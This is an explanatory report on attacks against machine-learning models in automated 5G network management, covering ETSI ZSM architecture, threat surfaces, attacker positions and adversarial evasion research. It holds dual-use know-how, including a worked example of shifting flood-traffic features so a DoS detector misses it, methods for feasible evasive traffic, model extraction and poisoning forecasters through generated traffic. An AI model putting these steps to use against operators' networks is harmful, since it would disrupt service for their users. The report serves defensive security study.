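# Attacks on machine learning in closed-loop network service management

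## What does machine learning do in closed-loop network management?

In closed-loop network management, software measures a telecommunications network, analyses the measurements, chooses a change, makes it and measures again. Engineers set the goals and limits, but they need not approve each step. Operators want this because 5G networks run much of their equipment as software and can reconfigure it at any time, which makes the networks flexible but very hard to manage by hand. Machine learning (ML), in which a program derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules an engineer wrote, can supply many of the judgements in these loops.

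*ZSM Security* (Benzaid and Taleb, 2020) gives an example. A link inside an operator's network develops a fault, and a virtual network function (VNF), a piece of network equipment that runs as software, stops responding. Data-collection software receives a fault event and publishes it for other software to read. A decision-making service reads the event, works out that the link is at fault and requests a configuration change. Control software then reconfigures a virtual switch to reroute the traffic.

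The fault event in this example reported that a VNF was silent but included no information about a link. An overloaded VNF can also fall silent, and Benzaid and Taleb note that the loop might then give it more computing resources or start extra copies of it. The same report can therefore lead to quite different changes in the network, depending on the diagnosis. Operators use models for this kind of diagnosis.

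### The architecture around the loop

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a framework called Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM) for this kind of automation. Its reference architecture (ETSI, 2019) splits the work among management domains. A management domain is a part of the network, such as radio access, transport (the links between sites) or the core, that has its own management functions. The end-to-end (E2E) service management domain manages whole services that span several of these domains, but does not manage equipment directly. One such service is a connection from a factory's machines through the radio, transport and core networks to a data centre.

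Each domain contains similar groups of services. Data collection gathers telemetry, which consists of the measurements, events and logs that network elements send. Analytics turns telemetry into findings, and intelligence supports or makes decisions based on them. Orchestration runs the workflows that create, scale, connect and reconfigure resources. Control changes the state of individual devices and functions, and the E2E domain has no control services.

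Data services and an integration fabric connect these parts. Data services store what several functions need to share, including performance counters, alarms, packet captures, configurations and network topology maps. Management services register with the integration fabric, a messaging layer, and use it to find one another and to publish or subscribe to events.

In its 2021 specification of closed loops, ETSI maps these services onto four stages and a shared store of knowledge:

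| Loop stage | In a management domain | In the E2E domain | In the rerouting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Domain data collection | E2E service data collection | The fault event arrives |
| Analysis | Domain analytics | E2E service analytics | The evidence points to the link |
| Decision | Domain intelligence | E2E service intelligence | The loop chooses to reroute |
| Execution | Domain orchestration and control | E2E service orchestration | The switch gets a new configuration |
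| Knowledge | Domain data services | Domain and cross-domain data services | The store keeps the event for later use |

Real loops may not match the table exactly. ETSI requires only monitoring and execution, and recommends at least one stage of analysis and decision between them. Suppliers may divide that stage further. In Benzaid and Taleb's example, one service both diagnoses the link and chooses the remedy. A loop may also collect data from one set of equipment and change another, and it can change another closed loop.

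ETSI's 2019 architecture illustrates the middle of the cycle with a worked example. An anomaly notification triggers an incident-analysis service, which may look up the network topology, search stored logs and aggregate data before it publishes its findings. Domain intelligence uses the findings to decide to repair the fault, and orchestration runs a repair workflow that can reconfigure the resource and then test it. The loop repeats its repair attempts while the anomaly persists. If no local remedy works, it can pass the problem to another management system or to a human operator.

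Every stage can write its results to the shared knowledge store and read what other stages have stored there, subject to access rights. ETSI includes past insights, workflows and actions in the stored data. A loop can therefore use its conclusions about one fault as evidence when it analyzes the next.

### What the models do

ETSI does not specify how a closed loop gets from monitoring to execution, so the loop can use rules, operator policies or ML. Benzaid and Taleb describe growing use of deep learning (ML with many-layered neural networks) to classify and forecast traffic, predict how users move, allocate resources and secure the network.

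Traffic forecasting models predict the load at a given place and time, so the loop can add capacity or shift traffic before congestion sets in. If the forecast is too low, the network lacks capacity when users arrive, and if it is too high, the operator runs idle equipment.

Anomaly detection looks for conditions that ordinary indicators miss. ETSI gives the example of a short or local fault, or a local shortage of capacity, that occurs while the service's key performance indicators (KPIs) look normal. Domain intelligence can respond to a detection by making a repair or adding resources. Because the KPIs can't confirm the problem, the loop has to rely on the model's analysis of finer data.

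Fault diagnosis follows detection. A root-cause model correlates several faults and uses the dependencies between components to identify a probable cause. That cause determines the workflow, such as rerouting traffic around a bad link or scaling an overloaded function.

Resource allocation sets how much computing power or network capacity a service receives, and orchestration applies the result by enlarging a function, starting new instances or shutting some down. Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian operator, uses an AI system called Fractal to create network capacity autonomously, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026).

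Attack detection searches security events for known patterns and suspicious behaviour. ETSI asks that the framework also support automated prevention and mitigation, so a finding can lead directly to a change in the network. For instance, orchestration can install a chain of protective functions in the path of the traffic. Benzaid and Taleb give the example of a firewall, a function that inspects packet contents, and an intrusion prevention system.

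The models also need maintenance, because networks change and a model that fitted last year's traffic may fit this year's badly. ETSI describes something close to a second loop for this. One service measures how well a deployed model performs, and another uses the result to choose a remedy, such as retraining, replacing or pausing the model. A model can be updated with new input data periodically or at any time.

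ETSI's 2019 architecture defines services that support decisions. These services manage models and their training data, and maintain a machine-readable collection of known faults and remedies meant to replace manuals. The architecture left the services that make decisions and plan actions to later specifications. Under the 2021 specification, a supplier may also deliver a ready-made loop with proprietary internal stages. An operator can govern such a loop through its external interfaces but cannot see how it reaches a decision.

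### Domain intelligence and E2E intelligence

ETSI describes domain intelligence and E2E service intelligence in almost the same words. Both drive closed loops and allow varying degrees of human oversight, with full autonomy as the final stage. They differ in the data they can access and the resources they can change.

Domain intelligence uses telemetry and analytics from its own domain, often in fine detail, and may also use data from elsewhere. ETSI notes that software inside a domain may use data sampled at a high frequency, while other domains need only aggregates or a slower stream. Domain intelligence makes decisions about the resources and services of its domain, and it can act on those decisions almost directly because domain orchestration and control sit next to it. In radio networks that follow the open O-RAN architecture, for example, applications on a dedicated controller make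 such decisions.

E2E service intelligence relies mostly on information from the domains. It analyzes service-level indicators and the causes of faults that cross domain boundaries, and it checks whether a service still meets its service-level agreement (SLA), the performance that the operator has promised a customer. To monitor a promise such as a maximum delay, the E2E domain splits it into conditions that each domain can check, and the domains send a notification when a condition is no longer met.

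E2E intelligence acts indirectly. E2E orchestration delegates work to the orchestration services of the individual domains, which make the changes. A wrong decision in a transport domain first affects transport equipment, but one at the E2E level can set off changes in radio, transport and core at once. The E2E level is also further from the raw measurements. If a domain sends up a false summary, E2E intelligence may have little else to check it against, although ETSI's architecture allows E2E tests of a running service.

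### How loops work together

A large network runs many loops at once. ETSI's 2021 specification arranges any two of them either hierarchically or as peers. In a hierarchy, a superior loop has authority over a subordinate loop in some defined respect. Between peers, there is a reason for the loops to influence each other, but neither is responsible for the other. Both arrangements can exist within a single domain or between the end-to-end (E2E) domain and a domain below it.

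A superior loop delegates a goal to a subordinate loop, with policies that set how freely the subordinate may pursue it. If the subordinate cannot reach the goal with the means it has, it escalates the problem to the superior loop and can include a record of the remedies it has tried. A superior loop is needed because subordinates that each optimise their own domain may still make the whole service worse or interfere with one another. Peer loops cooperate by exchanging goals, models and information, and may request help from each other with a fault.

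ETSI adds a security-relevant caution that a loop should consider how accurate and timely the information from another loop is, above all when it controls subordinates.

Loops can also conflict, for example when one tries to save energy by switching equipment off while another tries to raise capacity on the same equipment. In ETSI's design, a coordination service collects the loops' action plans before execution, compares their target resources and scheduled times, reports conflicts and selects the best combination of plans. If two loops still try to change the same thing at the same time, a priority value can determine which goes first. After execution, an impact assessment should find unwanted outcomes, trace them to the action responsible and work out how to undo them. ETSI left most of these post-execution capabilities to future specifications, so the 2021 design covers preventing conflicts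 in more detail than recognising a bad action afterwards.

Some loops span more than one domain. ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation Security aspects* (2026) describes a loop that monitors through the E2E domain's data collection and executes through another domain's orchestration and control services. The loop depends on both domains, which may have different security capabilities and deserve different degrees of trust.

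### How far operators have automated

The industry measures automation on a six-level scale from TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and technology companies. The scale runs from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). The important step for this subject is from Level 3 to Level 4. According to a TM Forum report that Nokia distributes, machines at Level 3 help people make decisions and still rely on human oversight, while machines at Level 4 make decisions autonomously.

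Level 4 announcements are easy to misread. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) notes that TM Forum limits Level 4 to "select scenarios" and measures it for a defined network task. An operator can hold a Level 4 certificate for repairing radio faults while its staff still plan upgrades by hand.

The number of Level 4 certifications for autonomous networks rose from 15 at six service providers to 53 at 20 in about a year, and 87% of them came from Asia, according to figures from TM Forum's chief executive in TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). Almost 40% of the world's service providers now have ambitious targets for autonomous networks, up from 25% a year earlier. In Bain & Company's *Accelerating autonomous networks*, 20% of surveyed operators report Level 4 or 5 in select domains.

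Averages over whole networks are much lower. Research by IBM and TM Forum found a mean level of 1.9 across network domains, according to IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*. An operator can have some use cases at Level 4 and still have a lower average across its network. Telefónica ended 2025 with 12 Level 4 use cases in full operation, Computer Weekly reports, but its target for the network average is 3.75 by 2028. It aims to reach Level 4 in Spain, Brazil and Germany by 2030, according to TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026).

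Malaysia's Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) and its supplier Ericsson obtained Level 4 validation for managing faults in DNB's national 5G radio access network, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026). The validation covers three of the five fault categories that TM Forum assesses: equipment, communications and environmental faults. By DNB's count, these make up 98% of the incidents in daily operation. The system works roughly like the loop in the opening example. It uses closed loops with AI-based root-cause analysis and AI agents to detect, diagnose and resolve faults under human supervision.

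ETSI leaves operators to choose which decisions still need a person's approval, so two operators with the same software can choose differently. Its architecture requires that operators can limit automated decisions with their own rules and policies, and these policies set the level of human oversight and the conditions for escalation. The 2021 specification lets people approve or reject a loop's actions. ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 2* (2022) adds ways to limit what a loop may do and to set pause points, which allow outside control over a loop while it runs.

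In Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, operators scored their own autonomy on separate tasks. Energy efficiency, service assurance (keeping services at their promised quality) and network optimisation average 3.9, while network change management, which runs from setting up services to upgrading the network, averages only 1.9. The scores are self-reported, and the sample for network optimisation was small. The wide gap still suggests, indirectly, that people do or approve much of the work of changing equipment and configurations, while loops that tune a running service or keep it healthy nearly decide alone.

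The scores do not show how an operator would treat a case like the rerouting example. The loop changes a switch's configuration, but it does so to repair a service, so an operator may well count the change as assurance and let the loop run without approval.

TM Forum (2026) already validates some of these levels against evidence that operators submit. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think-tank, to add tests on live networks in China. The tests are meant to check performance against the autonomy levels and assess the business impact.

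### Terms for attacks on the models

Four terms describe most attacks on these models. Evasion means crafting an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, for instance by altering measurements just enough that a diagnosis model reports a healthy link as faulty. Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. A model that is retrained on fresh telemetry can still be poisoned long after it is installed. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and learned parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and has to use other information, such as how its outputs change with its inputs.

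## Which parts of the loop can an attacker reach?

Benzaid and Taleb argue that an attacker can misuse a closed loop by crafting inputs to its models. Such inputs could make E2E service intelligence forecast a service's resource needs wrongly or trigger the wrong management policy, such as a needless reconfiguration or scaling. They expect these attacks to degrade performance, cost money and endanger SLAs and security guarantees. They say domain intelligence is open to the same attacks.

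Benzaid and Taleb's third example is a model that detects denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, which overload a target until legitimate users can't reach it. When the model labels traffic as malicious, the network controller configures a switch to drop packets from that sender. If the attacker adjusts the traffic so that the model labels it benign, the controller doesn't do this and the flood reaches the target. They tested such a detector on a public set of network traffic records, but their forecasting and policy examples rest on reasoning from the ZSM architecture.

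An attacker can get a crafted input to a model in two ways. The first, which this section calls tampering, is to break into the management system or a connection to it and alter data there. The second is to use a connection the attacker is allowed to use to send traffic or reports that mislead the model. For example, a customer could generate heavy traffic every night for a month and then stop, leaving the operator's forecasting model to predict a load that won't come. A check for altered data would not detect this, because the measurements the model received were accurate.

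### Tampering at each stage

In its 2026 study of closed-loop security, ETSI identifies what an attacker could alter or steal at each stage of the loop. It derives the threats from the architecture and a public catalogue of attack patterns, so they are possible attacks rather than a record of incidents.

At the monitoring stage, an attacker can alter performance measurements or logs. False measurements distort the analysis, and the loop drifts from its goal or fails to reach it. Altered logs can hide the attack, and they can also cause wrong actions, because the loop responds to abnormal state changes recorded in logs. ETSI's 2019 architecture relies on logs to monitor the health of software that produces no ordinary measurements or alarms. For that software, the loop may have no second source to compare with a falsified log. The loop also uses monitoring data to check how the network reacted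 to its last change, so false data could make a failed repair look like a success.

At the analysis stage, an attacker can change the results. Other services subscribe to an anomaly detector's findings, so one altered finding misinforms all of them, and domain intelligence may never receive the trigger for the right decision. An attacker can also change the conditions the loop watches for, such as a limit on resource use. If the attacker raises the limit or switches the condition off, the loop gets no warning when resources run short. ETSI notes that the loop may then react as if it had resources it lacks.

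These alarm conditions are more exposed than most of the analysis stage. In the 2019 architecture, ETSI requires every domain to offer its condition-detection service to authorised users outside the domain, who can create, change, delete or deactivate conditions. Someone with stolen credentials from a neighbouring domain might therefore reach the conditions without entering the domain they protect. An operator can, however, keep the anomaly detector internal. Similarly, at the E2E level, the operator can hide the services that manage models and training data but must expose those that manage policies and service-quality targets.

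ETSI lists two kinds of tampering and two kinds of theft at the decision stage. In the first kind of tampering, an attacker plants or modifies training samples, which causes wrong predictions after the next training run. The damage can outlast the current model because the training store may also collect data for future models. In the second kind, an attacker falsifies the assessment of a deployed model, which could remove a sound model or keep a failing one in service.

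An attacker can steal the models and the knowledge base of known faults and their causes. Neither theft immediately changes what the loop does. With a stolen model, the attacker can study how the loop makes decisions and prepare a white-box attack. A stolen knowledge base lists the network's known problems.

At the execution stage, the main targets are the inventory, which lists available resources and running services, and the catalogue, which holds the models that orchestration uses to build services. If an attacker falsifies the inventory, the loop plans to use resources that don't exist or overlooks ones that do. If an attacker falsifies a catalogue entry, orchestration can carry out every step correctly and still build the wrong service, for example one with the wrong coverage area or service level.

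The loop also uses a map of the network's topology. ETSI treats the theft of this map as a threat because it helps an attacker choose what to disrupt. Benzaid and Taleb describe how an attacker could also alter it. If the shared data services accept queries without checking them, a malicious query can insert fake links or nodes into the stored topology. The loop might then try to route traffic over a link that doesn't exist.

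An attacker can also change what the loop is meant to achieve without touching any of its four stages. Operators steer loops with goals, policies and intents. An intent specifies the desired result and leaves the method to the system. In an example that ETSI takes from Benzaid and Taleb, an intent specifies high security for web traffic leaving one network slice, a virtual network set aside for a particular use. The system responds with a chain of three protective functions, including a firewall. If an attacker changes "high" to "low", the slice gets only the firewall and is left exposed, even if every model in the loop works properly.

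### What the threat tables leave out

ETSI summarises the 2026 threats in two tables, one for the implementation of a single loop and one for coordination between loops and control from outside. Neither table lists evasion. The decision-stage entries are the four above: altered training data, altered assessments, stolen models and leaked knowledge. An operator who used the tables as a checklist would protect the models and their stored data, but could overlook a sender whose permitted traffic misleads the models.

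A few entries come close. The entry on training data covers an attacker who implants malicious samples, and could be read to include misleading traffic that the operator later uses for training. However, ETSI classes it as tampering and proposes integrity protection and access control, which don't stop an authorised sender. The entry on content spoofing covers content that an attacker modifies at its source, but it belongs to a category of attacks that exploit trust in a false identity or forged message. The text also retells Benzaid and Taleb's scenario of a fake fault event that misleads domain intelligence, but ETSI places it under tampering with the loop's goal and omits it from the tables.

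ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); General Security Aspects* (2021) covered this subject five years earlier, in a separate table of attacks on machine learning adapted from an open catalogue called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. According to the table, evasion requires no access to the training data, because the attacker only has to corrupt the query that the model receives. The table also lists pre-trained models with a backdoor (a hidden fault that a particular input triggers) and the tainting of training data through a feedback loop. ETSI marks both analytics and intelligence services as affected.

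ETSI's choice of method probably explains the gap. For the 2026 study, it took its threat categories from a different part of the 2021 study, which draws on a general catalogue of attacks on software and systems. Those categories cover spoofing, misuse of functions, manipulation of data and subversion of access control. They fit break-ins well, but none clearly covers a valid message that a model interprets incorrectly.

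The 2021 ETSI study scores conventional threats by impact and likelihood but doesn't score attacks on machine learning, so an operator can't use it to judge whether evasion deserves more or less attention than a break-in. It gives the highest score, 8 out of 8, to tampering with management data in the E2E domain. The attacker is either an insider with the necessary privileges or an outsider who has already gained access and then raised their privileges. The scores assume that no security controls are in place, so they overstate the risk to a well-protected network.

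### Attacker positions

Which parts of the loop an attacker can reach depends on the access they already have. Benzaid and Taleb consider a compromised management domain, a malicious customer of the operator's online storefront and a compromised network function that sends wrong monitoring data. ETSI also lists suppliers, partners, competitors, insiders and states as possible sources of attack. For radio networks, *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces which components of an O-RAN network produce which data and which applications use them.

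The table combines these accounts. The second column gives what someone in each position can influence through ordinary access, before any further break-in.

| Position | Can write to or influence | Models that read it | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber device | Its own traffic, radio signals and measurements | Traffic classifiers and forecasters; radio-control models, mostly through aggregates | Misleading content |
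| Paying tenant | Load on its own service; service orders and intents | Forecasting and resource-allocation models, including at the E2E level | Misleading content |
| Compromised network function | Counters, alarms and logs about itself | Domain anomaly detection and fault diagnosis | False reports over a permitted connection |
| Dishonest partner domain | Performance summaries, condition notices, inventory and shared data | E2E analytics and intelligence | Misleading content; tampering if shared stores are poorly protected |
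| Third-party application | Its own decisions, policies and supporting information | Models in other applications that use its output | Misleading content; tampering if it has excessive rights |
| Software or data supplier | Pre-trained models, training data and ready-made loops | Any model that the operator trains on the data or installs | Tampering before delivery |

The rows for subscriber devices and tenants are mostly inferences from the paths data take. In O-RAN, devices and radio units produce raw signals and radio measurements. Other parts of the base station turn these into performance measurements and send them to the near-real-time RAN intelligent controller (RIC). Applications on this controller, called xApps, read the measurements and send back control decisions, typically within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. A phone's behaviour can therefore affect an xApp's input quickly. The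 phone's data are usually mixed with data from other phones, so one phone should have more influence in a quiet cell than in a busy one.

Mayhoub and colleagues also describe dApps, a research proposal for applications that would run on or near the base station's processing units and react in under 10 milliseconds. They would use radio data locally instead of waiting for summaries at the controller, so there would be less averaging between a device's signal and the decision.

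A tenant can influence a forecast through the load it generates, as in the example of the nightly traffic. It can also attack more directly if the operator protects its ordering interface badly. Benzaid and Taleb describe an attacker who creates services that demand large amounts of capacity until the network runs out. The orchestration service carries out the orders, so the attacker doesn't need to fool a model.

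A compromised network function is an intermediate case between the two routes. The attacker has broken into the function but needn't break into the management system that receives its reports. The reports come from the expected sender over the expected connection, and nobody alters them on the way. Authentication and integrity checks can confirm this without revealing that the load the function reports for itself is false.

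Third-party applications matter because O-RAN lets operators add software from many suppliers to the network. Some of these applications are xApps. Others are rApps, which run on a slower controller, use data from across the network and work in loops longer than a second. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, rApps can send policies and supporting information to the near-real-time controller for xApps to use, and can manage the training of xApps' models. A malicious rApp could therefore influence another supplier's xApp through the policies and information it sends or through the training of the xApp's model.

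A supplier can attack before the operator has installed anything. ETSI rates fake data or services from the supply chain at 6 out of 8 for E2E service intelligence, with high impact and high likelihood. If the supplier plants a backdoor, it stays inactive until its trigger arrives, but someone else can send the trigger. An accomplice with an ordinary subscription might be able to send it as permitted traffic, if the affected model takes that kind of traffic as input.

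Attackers in several of these positions can also learn about a model before they try to mislead it. ETSI's list of threats to E2E analytics and intelligence includes probing through ordinary interactions, in which an attacker sends inputs and draws conclusions from the responses. A tenant can do something similar by changing its load and watching when its service gains capacity, which looks like normal use.

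### Why E2E intelligence inherits errors

E2E service intelligence gets most of its data from the domains. In ETSI's 2019 architecture, even the E2E inventory aggregates what the domains report, and the probes that track user experience, for example by detecting frozen video, are in the domains. An attacker on a single device or network function therefore usually has to get a false value past a domain's own analysis before that value can affect an E2E decision.

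Averaging across a domain gives some protection against small distortions. If one cell reports a false load, the domain's average may barely move. But an attacker who controls the domain's reporting can falsify the average itself.

Suppose a partner runs the transport domain and overstates its free capacity. Before the E2E domain sets up a new service, its feasibility check queries each domain about whether it can provide its part. The partner says yes, so E2E orchestration has the radio, transport and core domains configure the service. When the service exceeds its promised delay, the E2E root-cause model compares reports from all three. If the partner's reports still show no fault, the model may attribute the problem to the radio or core domain, and the loop may start to change equipment that works.

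The feasibility check offers limited protection against a dishonest domain because each domain reports on its own part of the service. ETSI allows checks ranging from a quick check of whether a domain offers the service at all to a full assignment and reservation of resources. The result can include a confidence statement when availability is uncertain, but a dishonest domain can falsify this as easily as it can falsify its spare capacity. An active test of the finished service could expose the false report, but ETSI makes support for the E2E testing service optional.

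Attackers could also use the data stores that the domains share. Benzaid and Taleb warn that a malicious domain could exploit a poorly protected query interface to read or change another domain's data. If it changed the data, the E2E level would receive false information about an honest domain, whose operator might see nothing unusual in its own systems.

The E2E level has few direct measurements for an attacker to falsify, but it is more exposed on the customer side than the domains below it. Storefronts and business applications use its services to order, change and end connections, and ETSI warns that all the usual security risks of open web applications can apply to them.

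ETSI notes that an operator's trust in a domain can also change over time, for example when the domain upgrades its software or takes on new customers. The 2019 architecture calls for operators to verify management functions before use, monitor them continuously and audit them periodically. However, ETSI lets operators omit these checks in domains that they trust by default for organisational reasons. If an attacker takes over such a domain, the operator may check its false reports less closely than accurate ones from an outside partner.

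## How can a model in the loop be made to decide wrongly?

An attacker who can reach a model's inputs still has to work out which change to make. Most random changes achieve nothing, and a large one may stand out or weaken the attack it is meant to disguise. Evasion methods use the model, or a copy of it, to find a small change that flips the output. An attacker who uses poisoning may have left the network by the time the model makes its mistake.

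### A detector small enough to check by hand

Suppose an operator runs a detector that scores each traffic flow, meaning the packets of one connection. It uses three features scaled from 0 to 1: the packet rate, the variation in packet size and the share of very short packets. The detector multiplies them by weights of 2, -1 and 0.5, adds the results and applies an offset of -1:

score = 2x₁ - x₂ + 0.5x₃ - 1

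A positive score means "attack". A flood with the features (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) scores 1.8 - 0.2 + 0.2 - 1 = 0.8, so the loop blocks the sender.

Now the attacker moves each feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the packet rate and the share of short packets and raises the variation in packet size. The new features are (0.65, 0.45, 0.15), and the score is 1.3 - 0.45 + 0.075 - 1 = -0.075. The detector labels the flow as normal, so the flood passes.

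This works because all three changes lower the score, by a total of 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.875. If the attacker had raised all three features by 0.25 instead, the effects would have partly cancelled out and the score would have risen. The more features a detector uses, the smaller each change can be. With 80 features and weights of average size 1, shifting each feature by just over 0.01 would cancel a score of 0.8.

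The attacker could also lower only the packet rate, from 0.9 to just under 0.5, and leave the other two features unchanged. Either way, disguising the flood makes it slower and so less damaging.

### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, since the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each feature at the current input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) turns this into a formula:

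x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original flow, y its correct label and θ the model's learned parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the loss changes with each feature. The formula keeps only the direction for each feature and takes a step of size ε that way. For the three-feature detector and ε = 0.25, it gives the changes above.

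FGSM takes a single step, but in a neural network the best direction can change along the way. The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. It also clips each feature to within ε of its original value, so the total change stays within the same limit as in FGSM.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to change as few features as possible. It ranks the features by how strongly changing each one pushes the output towards the wrong answer, then alters only the highest-ranked ones. In the small example, this means lowering only the packet rate.

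### Benzaid and Taleb's experiment

In their 2020 article, Benzaid and Taleb tried all three methods on the denial-of-service detector, an early test of this kind of attack for zero-touch management. The detector was a neural network with several layers. They used only the normal and denial-of-service flows from CICIDS2017, a public dataset of recorded network flows, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The model was 99.65% accurate on the unaltered test flows.

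They then assumed a white-box attacker and altered the test flows so that the model would label attacks as normal traffic or vice versa. Accuracy fell by more than 58% under every method, and by up to 86.83% under BIM. Since the model started close to 100%, in the worst case it classified only about 13% of the altered flows correctly. JSMA changed 14% of the features on average, compared with 78% for FGSM and BIM.

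Benzaid and Taleb also tested a defence called adversarial training, in which the model trains on altered flows with their correct labels. Training on FGSM examples made the model much more resistant to FGSM, and the same was true for BIM. Against JSMA, training on BIM examples helped more than training on FGSM examples. These results are encouraging for an operator who knows which method the attacker will use, but they warn that adversarial training fails against black-box attacks.

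The experiment shows that a detector with near-perfect test results can fail badly on slightly different input values. It is weaker evidence about a live network. It used one offline dataset, and no controller acted on the model's labels, so it did not test how a closed loop would respond to the mistakes. The values of ε also went up to 1, which would let any feature vary across its whole range if the features were scaled from 0 to 1, as is common. Benzaid and Taleb did not show that anyone could send traffic with the altered features, although they note that JSMA's smaller changes make this more feasible.

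Yang, El Rajab and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AutoML for Zero-Touch Network Security*, repeated the experiment with a different kind of model, an attack detector they built from decision trees, which classify a flow through a series of yes-or-no tests. They used samples from CICIDS2017 and from 5G-NIDD, recorded on a 5G test network at the University of Oulu in Finland. Besides FGSM and BIM, they used a decision tree attack, which alters a flow's features so that it ends up on a branch with a different classification.

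The table gives the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100%.

| Attack on the detector | CICIDS2017 | 5G-NIDD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Decision tree attack | 3.2% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 48.4% | 5.9% |
| BIM | 59.3% | 0.1% |

The most damaging method on one dataset was the least damaging on the other, so a detector that withstands one attack on one dataset may still be weak. The study also shows that accuracy can mislead. Under the decision tree attack on CICIDS2017, the detector found only 1.8% of the attacks but was still 78.6% accurate, because most of the flows were normal and it labelled them correctly. An operator who watched only accuracy would see a mediocre model while the loop let nearly every flood through.

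Yang and colleagues then trained a second model to recognise altered samples, used it to remove them from the training data, and retrained the detector. The detector's scores returned almost to their original level. However, the second model was trained on samples made with the same attack it had to catch, which is easier than catching an unfamiliar one.

### Traffic that an attacker can actually send

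The methods above change feature values directly, but an attacker on a network has to change them through the packets it sends. The detector calculates its features from those packets, so the features depend on one another. Take a flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, with an average packet size of 500 bytes. FGSM changes each number separately, so it might produce 10 packets, 5,200 bytes and an average of 450, which is impossible because the average would have to be 520. Other features may be outside the sender's control, such as how quickly the victim replies. The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack.

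In *SAGE-5GC*, Manca, Scano and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in the 5G core, the part of the network that handles authentication, mobility and sessions. They study detectors that monitor the Packet Forwarding Control Protocol (PFCP), which core functions use to set up and manage users' data sessions. A gradient method applied to PFCP features can produce invalid fields, contradictory flags or malformed messages. The receiving function would reject such a message, so the attack would fail even if the detector missed it.

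They therefore define a change as feasible only if some real packet has exactly the altered features, follows the protocol and keeps the attack working. Their attacker changes only the features a sender controls and has no access to the detector's parameters. The attacker uses a genetic algorithm instead of following a gradient. The algorithm generates many variants, keeps those with the best results and combines them into new ones. Even with these limits, the attack made detection substantially worse.

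In this test, however, Manca and colleagues assume an attacker who can inject or forge control messages inside the core, knows how the detector calculates its features and can see its anomaly scores. A compromised network function might let an attacker inject or forge the messages, but an ordinary subscriber would have none of this access or knowledge.

Other experiments give the attacker less knowledge of the model. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (Zolbayar, 2022) used a generative network to create flows that respect the constraints of real network traffic. On average, these flows evaded two neural-network detectors 99% of the time in the white-box setting, 85% in the black-box setting and 70% in a more restricted black-box setting.

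*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who learns only whether traffic gets through and must preserve the function of the original attack. The method succeeded more than 96.65% of the time against six detectors in 80 scenarios. This rate can't be compared directly with Zolbayar's figures because the detectors and traffic differ, but it suggests that having to send real packets makes evasion harder without preventing it. The attack also points to a weakness of automatic blocking, because a loop that drops a sender's packets at once reveals the detector's decision to that sender.

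Making altered traffic look natural can help the attacker once the operator adds a filter. *NetDiffuser* (2026) does this with a diffusion model, a kind of generative model. In one test, plain FGSM cut a small neural network's accuracy from 89.12% to 16.43%, while NetDiffuser's version of FGSM cut it only to 65.71%. A filter then removed the inputs it recognised as altered, catching more of those from plain FGSM. Accuracy on the remaining traffic was 62.23% for plain FGSM and 46.84% for NetDiffuser's version.

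Benzaid and Taleb's results therefore probably overstate what plain FGSM would do to a detector behind a filter. They may also understate the threat, because they cannot show what an attacker could achieve by designing traffic to get past the filter.

### Working without the model's internals

FGSM, BIM and JSMA need the model's gradients, which an outsider doesn't have. The attacker can instead train a substitute model that behaves like the target on the same task, using similar data or pairs of inputs and observed responses from the target. Because the attacker has full access to the substitute, they can apply a white-box method to it and send the resulting inputs to the target.

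Such inputs often work because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, a property called transferability. The three-feature detector shows why a rough copy can be enough. Suppose the attacker's substitute has weights of 1.6, -1.2 and 0.3 instead of 2, -1 and 0.5. FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, which are all correct, so the attacker makes the same changes as before and the detector misses the flood. If the substitute's third weight had the wrong sign, the same step size would lower the score only to 0.175, and the detector would still catch the flow.

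A substitute model therefore has to match the target in the ways that matter to the attack, and the attacker usually needs some knowledge of the system to build one. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), an attack on software that steers users between radio cells, the attacker has to know which steering method the network uses before building a copy of its prediction model.

Model extraction aims for a closer copy. The attacker sends the target many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to reconstruct the model's parameters or something nearly equivalent. Yang and colleagues note that a model's response time can also reveal information. Benzaid and Taleb cite successful extractions from commercial machine learning services, including those of Amazon and Microsoft. These services return an output for every query. A model inside a management system usually doesn't, so an outsider would have to infer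 its outputs from their effects, which makes extraction slower and less exact. With an extracted copy, as with a stolen model, the attacker can prepare an evasion attack offline, without further queries that the operator might notice.

### Poisoning a traffic forecaster

Yang and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit the regular retraining that forecasting models need. They add that injecting new samples works best when the original model had little training data and needs more.

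Forecasters are also vulnerable because they learn to predict the next measurement from earlier ones, so an attacker who generates traffic supplies both the input and the "correct" answer. By contrast, someone usually has to label the training examples for an attack detector, and an attacker may have no access to the labels.

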